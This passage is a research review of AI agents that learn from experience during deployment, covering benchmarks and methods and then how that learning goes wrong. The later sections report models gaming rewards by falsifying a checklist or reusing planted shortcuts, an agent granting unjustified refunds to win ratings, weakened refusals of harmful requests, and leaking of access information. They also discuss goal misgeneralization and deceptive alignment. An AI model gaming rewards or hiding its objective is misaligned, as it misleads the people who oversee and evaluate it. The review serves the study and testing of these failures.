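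LaMer's developers trained Qwen3-4B on MineSweeper, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the simulated online shop Webshop. The table shows the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts after training with LaMer and with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods they tested.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
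| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

LaMer loses some first-attempt success in MineSweeper and Webshop but more than recovers it by the second attempt. When prompted to reflect on its failures, the untrained model solved at most 12.1% of the tasks in any of the three environments, so the training was essential.

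Part of LaMer's lead may come from variety rather than learning. Its attempts differed more from one another than those of agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and three different tries are more likely to include a success than three near-copies, even if the agent learns nothing between them. But what the agent remembered also mattered. It solved 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles with only raw attempts in its memory and 56.4% with only its reflections, which was slightly more than with both attempts and reflections. That fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that replacing raw attempts with a written summary cut copying to about 12%.

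The training also carried over to new kinds of task. In ALFWorld, a text-based household, LaMer trained on four types of chore and was tested on two others. It succeeded at 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. LaMer used the same number of training attempts but took about twice as long to train, because the episodes of a lifetime have to run one after another.

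Another remedy handles the rewards outside the prompt, without training the model. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EARN, which keeps scores for past actions and uses them to adjust the probabilities of the actions the language model proposes. An action earns less credit for a result the agent has already reached several times and more for a new high, which pushes the agent to look for better results. Towards the end of its budget, EARN stops experimenting and replays stored actions whenever the situation matches.

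Sun and colleagues compared average scores over the last four episodes in text adventures, ScienceWorld and the survival game Crafter. EARN had the best or tied-best score in 31 of 33 settings. In the text adventures, replay took the place of about four fifths of the calls to the language model in those episodes, so much of the final score comes from repeating a known solution. People wrote the learning rule rather than having the network acquire it.

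### In the context or in the weights

A deployed agent can also keep updating its weights. Experience in the context is available immediately, but it takes up space and has no effect once the software removes it. A weight update lasts and needs no space in the prompt, but it requires computation, and an update that helps with one task can harm another.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two on equal terms. Qwen3.5-9B worked through a series of different tasks in each of four environments: a software repository, a set of file apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from them and from further practice before moving on. The test therefore measures whether experience helps with the next task in the same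 environment, rather than with another attempt at the same task.

The software learned in context by keeping raw records of earlier attempts in the prompt. It updated its weights with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours attempts with above-average rewards. The table shows success rates using the context method that had the highest average when used alone.

| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
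|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context accounts for most of the gain. Adding weight updates contributed 2.2 points, which is small relative to the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, and in the file apps the combination did worse than context alone. However, weight updates raised the average by 1.1 to 6.3 points across all four ways of managing context that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried. A different training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the outcome, did not reliably help.

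The best context method kept only successful attempts. In the file apps, the two methods that did this reached about 78%, while the two that also kept failures reached 63% and 67%. In the software repository, however, keeping failures worked slightly better. Filtering out failures means the software uses the reward to choose which attempts the model sees, so the model doesn't have to interpret the reward itself. This is a sensible way to use rewards if a model tends to copy whatever is in its prompt.

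Experience in the context also led the agent to look up less documentation, which saved time, and to skip checks that a new task needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. Adding weight updates restored many of these checks and kept the time savings.

In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt with context alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted without checking. With both context and weight updates, it asked for the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. It succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with context alone and in all 16 with both. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not establish that the extra checks caused the higher success, and all their results come from one 9-billion-weight model and 109 tasks. The relative benefits of context and weight updates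 may also change with more experience. In the database environment, which had twice as many tasks as any other, weight updates alone did as well as context alone.

An agent can also learn in context first and move the result into its weights afterwards. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, let a model with its earlier attempts in the prompt act as a teacher. At each point in a recorded attempt, the teacher chooses the next action, and a student copy without the record learns to choose the same one. The student minimises

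$$-\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{a'_t \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid h_t,\, E)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a'_t \mid h_t)\right],$$

where E is the past experience and h_t is the history of the recorded attempt so far. The teacher's actions never run in the environment, so this step needs no new attempts.

On 749 programming tasks, the model succeeded 5.3% of the time without experience in its prompt and 76.4% of the time with it. After the transfer, it succeeded 51.4% of the time with an empty prompt. Training directly on the recorded attempts gave only 8.0%, probably because they include many failures. PPO reached 17.7% with 9.6 times as many attempts.

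These scores are for the same tasks the experience came from, and the record included a successful attempt at each one. The 76.4% therefore partly measures how well a model can reuse a solution it has already found, and the 51.4% how much of that remains after the transfer.

### Tests of kept notes

Many commercial agents keep notes instead of raw records. Their harness, the software that gives a language model its tools and runs its sessions, lets the model save files or short lessons and shows it some of them in later sessions. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether such notes help.

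Lenton and colleagues used puzzles from ARC, which require the agent to infer a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Over 200 rounds, 25 rules kept returning, each time with a new grid, so an agent could reuse a saved rule but not an old answer. The agent lost one point for each example of a rule, one for each wrong answer, and 16 for failing a puzzle. Afterwards they froze each agent and tested it on new grids for the same 25 rules and on 100 unseen rules. The table shows how many fewer points each agent lost than a copy whose memory they had wiped before every puzzle.

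| Model and what it keeps | Known rules | Unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, every example it has paid for | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, updated weights | 57% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, its own notes | 25% | None measurable |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |

The gains of 3% and 7% on unseen rules are within the margin of error. When working on their own, both models saved less with their notes than a simple program that stored old examples and showed them again.

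Often the right information existed but didn't reach the model. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but its harness showed only six notes per session, selected before the next puzzle was known. The right note appeared on 40 of 154 occasions. The expert guidance, which told the agent to write a program for each rule, test it, store it and reuse it, fixed most of this problem for GLM-5.3 Flash. It did not help Qwen3.5-9B, which made measurable savings only when GLM-5.3 Flash wrote the notes and both models had the guidance.

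Lenton and colleagues found the same problem in a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which they ran in three harnesses. With the standard instructions, its notes did not measurably reduce its spending in any of them. One harness kept only the notes that the model marked as global, and GPT-6 Luna never marked any. In another, it stored general advice that had no effect on its spending. With expert guidance, it spent 62% to 72% less on known rules in all three. The model could keep useful notes but did not work out on its own what to keep.

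No agent's notes helped measurably on unseen rules, even with guidance. Updating the weights did help, but the updates trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model with the expert guidance in its prompt. The 29% therefore doesn't show what an agent can gain from its own attempts. Neither reinforcement learning nor self-teaching worked when Lenton and colleagues tried them without the stronger model. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler set-up without it. After training, it solved between 47 and 52.

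Mirtaheri and colleagues found that past experience did help with new tasks, but their tasks shared an environment. An agent that has learned where a repository keeps its tests, or how an app expects a request, can use that fact again on the next task. Knowing the rule of one ARC puzzle is little help in finding the rule of another. Their agents also kept raw records, so the model didn't have to judge what to write down. *Continual Learning Bench*, a 2026 benchmark with six professional domains, compares frontier models that keep their experience with copies that don't. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite its finding that replaying raw records can beat purpose-built memory systems, which offers some support for the simpler approach.

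Stronger models may need less help. *ContinualSkillBench* reports that they benefit more reliably than weaker models from maintaining a collection of skills, and GLM-5.3 Flash gained more from its notes than Qwen3.5-9B. But GPT-6 Luna's failures without guidance show that a newer model doesn't automatically keep the right things, and Lenton and colleagues have not yet tested stronger models in depth on their harder puzzles.

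## How learning at deployment goes wrong

An agent that learns in context keeps changing its behavior after training ends, and it can perform worse in later episodes than in its first. The task may change so that old experience misleads the agent, or the agent may learn reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

### When the task changes

Suppose the corridor's goal stays in cell 6 for three episodes and then moves to cell 2. An agent that remembers the first three episodes walks right, finds cell 6 empty, and needs at least four more steps to reach cell 2. An agent without memory that always searches the left side first gets there in two steps. The agent with memory may not even turn back if it never had to search for a moved goal during meta-training.

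The dynamics can change as well. If the controls swap, moving "right" twice takes the agent to cell 2 instead of cell 6. LocoFormer adapted to a locked knee, but its input didn't include rewards, so it couldn't detect a change in what earns reward.

A long history can slow an agent's response to a change in the task. Suppose arm A of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.6, and arm B has paid 1 on all of its 50 pulls but now stops paying. An agent that averages all of B's results needs 34 losses before B looks worse than A. After 200 winning pulls, it would need 134 losses. An agent that averages only the last ten results switches after five losses, but it makes more mistakes when nothing changes. If B always pays 1 with probability 0.7, ten results average less than 0.6 about 15% of the time, and the agent then switches to A even though B is better.

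Run and Ding call this delay context inertia in their July 2026 survey. They distinguish it from stale imitation, in which an agent copies behaviour that earned high rewards before the change. To judge whether an entry c in the context C still helps, they compare the agent's prospects with and without it:

$$\nu_t(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s_t, a_t \mid C_t) - Q(s_t, a_t \mid C_t \setminus \{c\})\,\right],$$

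where Q is the expected future reward of the action the agent picks. In the corridor, the memory of a reward in cell 6 has a positive value until the goal moves and a negative one afterwards. If the goal later returns to cell 6, the value becomes positive again, so an agent that deletes memories only because they are old can lose something useful.

How much an agent should forget depends on how its tasks change. After an abrupt change, it should quickly stop relying on old evidence. If the change is gradual, it should give recent evidence more weight, and if old conditions return, it should be able to retrieve what it knew about them. Run and Ding point out that an agent that uses only recent experience can do well when changes go in one direction, while an agent that keeps everything can do well when tasks stay the same or return. A test with only one of these patterns can therefore make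 either agent look adaptive, depending on the pattern.

The agent may also have to detect the change on its own. If the goal has a 10% chance of moving at each reset, the chance that it hasn't moved since the agent last saw it is $0.9^k$ after k resets, which falls below one half at the seventh reset. An agent can learn to discount old evidence in this way if its training includes such changes. The DeepMind bandit agents similarly learned faster when payouts changed quickly.

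Run and Ding argue that a wide variety of training tasks isn't enough if the task never changes within a context. Training should include contexts that mix evidence from before and after a change, so that the network has to choose between them. AdA and ReLIC were not trained this way, because each of their worlds stayed the same for a whole lifetime.

Selecting or summarising memories brings further risks. A system that retrieves similar situations may return one from before a change, and a summary may leave out the single reward that revealed that change. Written lessons are especially risky because they can sound just as authoritative after they stop being true. The survey describes these failures mostly in conceptual terms and doesn't establish how common they are. Shchendrigin and colleagues provide one experimental example, in which GTrXL had trouble replacing old cues.

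### Shortcuts learned from feedback

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking that a model learns in training from reward hacking that develops at deployment, when the weights are fixed and feedback accumulates in the context.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) studied the second kind with tasks in which honest work couldn't earn a high reward. In one task, a language model could reach the required score only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to improve, and tried again with all of this still in its context.

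GPT-4o mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of the runs with repeated attempts. Extra tries alone probably don't explain the difference. With no exploit in 10,000 attempts, the true rate per attempt is probably below 0.03%, so a run would need more than 60 independent tries to have a 2% chance of an exploit. Three more capable models exploited the task more often, in up to 97% of runs. In a separate test, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini changed the code that computed its reward.

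These results show what a model can discover through repeated feedback, but not how often models cheat when honest work would succeed. McKee-Reid and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues that had linked feedback in the context to reward hacking earlier the same year.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on games that the models could win honestly. Each model had a simulated file system containing a planted shortcut, and software recorded whether the model used it. In one experiment, the models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a single context, with 20 runs per model. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before first using the shortcut, but after that they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it in this set-up.

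A simpler explanation for the behaviour Roth and colleagues call "addictive" is that a model no longer has to search for a shortcut it has already found. Differences between runs may also contribute. If a model cheated in every game of some runs and in no game of the others, one exploit would always be followed by another, even if the first didn't cause the second. But some first exploits came late, which suggests that differences between runs aren't the whole explanation. Deleting the first exploit from the context would show how much of the repetition depends on the model remembering it.

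Across 21 games and four types of exploit, twelve models cheated in 8.5% to 28.5% of three-game runs on average. The models cheated more in harder games. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

Incorrect feedback can mislead a model even when the model can't tamper with the task. *COBALT* (2026) gave language models wrong test results while they wrote code, and found that even the latest models often changed their programs to fit those results.

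### Bad habits from ordinary experience

An agent can also learn a harmful rule when nobody has planted a shortcut. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a language model that remembered its earlier conversations and ratings, and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

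This is one simulated history with ten test requests at each point, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. In a broader test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories from sales, service, medicine and finance, in which an action had earned good feedback but was wrong for the next case. Seven language models took the harmful action in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the histories. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average to 51.4%.

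Memory can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Shao and colleagues let Qwen3-Coder-480B write down strategies while it solved ordinary programming problems. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% without these notes to 54.4% with them. A control with equally long but unrelated notes would show whether the strategies caused the drop or whether extra text was enough.

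More experience doesn't necessarily correct the problem. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household as they accumulated memories of harmless tasks. Attacks on the agents soon succeeded more often, and no agent returned to its original level of safety. Safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of such failures by comparing each learning agent with a copy that couldn't learn. The agents were personal assistants based on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and they could update their instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not their weights. In one example, feedback on an earlier task led an assistant to adopt a rule that was useful there. The rule later made it disclose access information that the recipient didn't need, while the copy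 without the rule did not disclose it.

In nearly all comparisons, the learning agents completed more tasks than their copies, but they also had safety failures that the copies avoided. Das and colleagues searched for tasks where this would happen, so the results don't show how common such failures are in normal use. The paired design does strengthen the evidence that earlier learning caused the failures.

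### Exploits when reward labels hardly matter

These results may be consistent with Kwon and colleagues' finding that reversing the reward labels barely changes what some language models do, because a model can repeat an exploit without learning much from rewards. If it tends to copy what is in its context, one successful shortcut makes the next more likely, even if the score doesn't affect its behavior. This could explain much of the repetition in the Wordle games.

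Copying can't explain the first exploit, because the context doesn't yet contain one to copy. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' runs, besides scoring an old attempt, the feedback showed the model that honest work had failed, and the model then had to think of another approach. Kwon and colleagues' results for raw histories don't rule out this kind of learning.

The customer-service histories could involve either process. An experimenter could tell them apart by keeping the same refunds in the histories but giving them low ratings. If the agent still offered refunds, it would be copying its earlier actions, and if it stopped, the ratings would be influencing its choices.

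### Following the wrong guide

An agent can also fail because it ignores rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and it could observe its past rewards. During training, a second character sometimes visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow this character and to remember the order after the character disappeared.

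For the test, the researchers replaced the guide with one that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept collecting penalties. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, although the rewards it observed were enough to reveal the mistake. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, whereas it got stuck when the researchers flipped its view upside down.

Shah and colleagues call the first failure goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its abilities but used them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) first demonstrated such failures experimentally. In the first failure, the reward function was correct, but guides were always right during training, so "follow the guide" and "find the correct order" led to the same behaviour, and training did not favour the second.

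The example also shows a limit of the Bayesian account. An agent that is optimal for its training tasks assigns no probability to a bad guide, and the account does not define a best response to evidence that those tasks rule out. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of guides, so that it learns when to stop following one. This requires them to anticipate how a guide could be wrong.

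### Could the network have an objective of its own?

A more general concern is that training may produce a network that pursues its own objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. It calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer. The network's objective may match the training objective on the training tasks but differ from it on others. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red things instead of doors.

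Hubinger and colleagues named RL² and parallel work by Wang and colleagues as the research that seemed closest to producing mesa-optimizers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the concern extends beyond reinforcement learning, since a network that predicts the next word could also learn to optimize.

In the most worrying case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the network behaves well during training only to protect its own objective. To do this, the network must have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, understand something about what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Memory across episodes could make this easier, because the network could use it to work out the training objective before weight updates corrected its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this analysis speculative.

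One counter-argument is that an agent can learn in context without searching for plans. An agent can learn a bandit task by counting wins and losses, and Fang and Rajan's navigation network didn't plan full routes when it acted. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything. Whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal computation, so higher scores in later episodes don't show whether it is one.

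However, some trained networks do appear to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes planning inside a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Such a network could be planning for the intended goal, so planning by itself is not misalignment.

Deception may also be a disadvantage in training, because a network that looks for chances to pursue another objective has less computation left for the task. Hubinger and colleagues think this disadvantage could be small on complex tasks. They also leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Shah and colleagues' definition avoids this question because it depends only on behaviour. The agent with the bad guide pursued the wrong goal whether or not its network represented that goal explicitly, so developers need to test for such failures even if they doubt that mesa-optimizers will arise.

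### Testing beyond the first episode

An agent that passed a test in its first episode has the same weights in its twentieth, but its input now includes a long record of its own actions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that running a system for longer, or giving it more memories, already makes its conditions different from those in training. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent would have passed a test at round 50 and failed one at round 60.

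Shah and colleagues give a simpler example that doesn't depend on memory. Their agent collected apples in a grid world and could pick up shields against monsters. In its 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. Training in 100-step episodes fixed this, even though they were half as long as the tests, because they included periods without monsters.

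Run and Ding recommend tests in which the task changes and later changes back. After each change, the tester gives the frozen network two contexts that differ only in whether they include convincing experience from before the change. The loss from stale experience is

$$S_{\text{stale}} = J(\text{current evidence}) - J(\text{current evidence} + \text{stale evidence}),$$

where J is the agent's performance. The tester should also report how far performance drops after each change, how long the agent takes to recover, and how well it does when the old task returns. An average over the whole lifetime can hide all of these.

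A tester can check whether learning caused a failure by running a copy of the agent that doesn't learn, as Das and colleagues did. They also turned off further learning during their safety tests so that the tests wouldn't change the agents.

The number of lifetimes matters as well as their length. If one exploit makes the next more likely, 1,000 episodes from 20 lifetimes provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent tests. If a failure develops in 2% of lifetimes, a tester who samples 20 will miss it about two thirds of the time, and needs 149 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

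When that many long tests cost too much, developers can limit how long an agent keeps its memory. If only the context has changed, clearing it restores the agent that took the first-episode test but also erases everything useful the agent has learned since.
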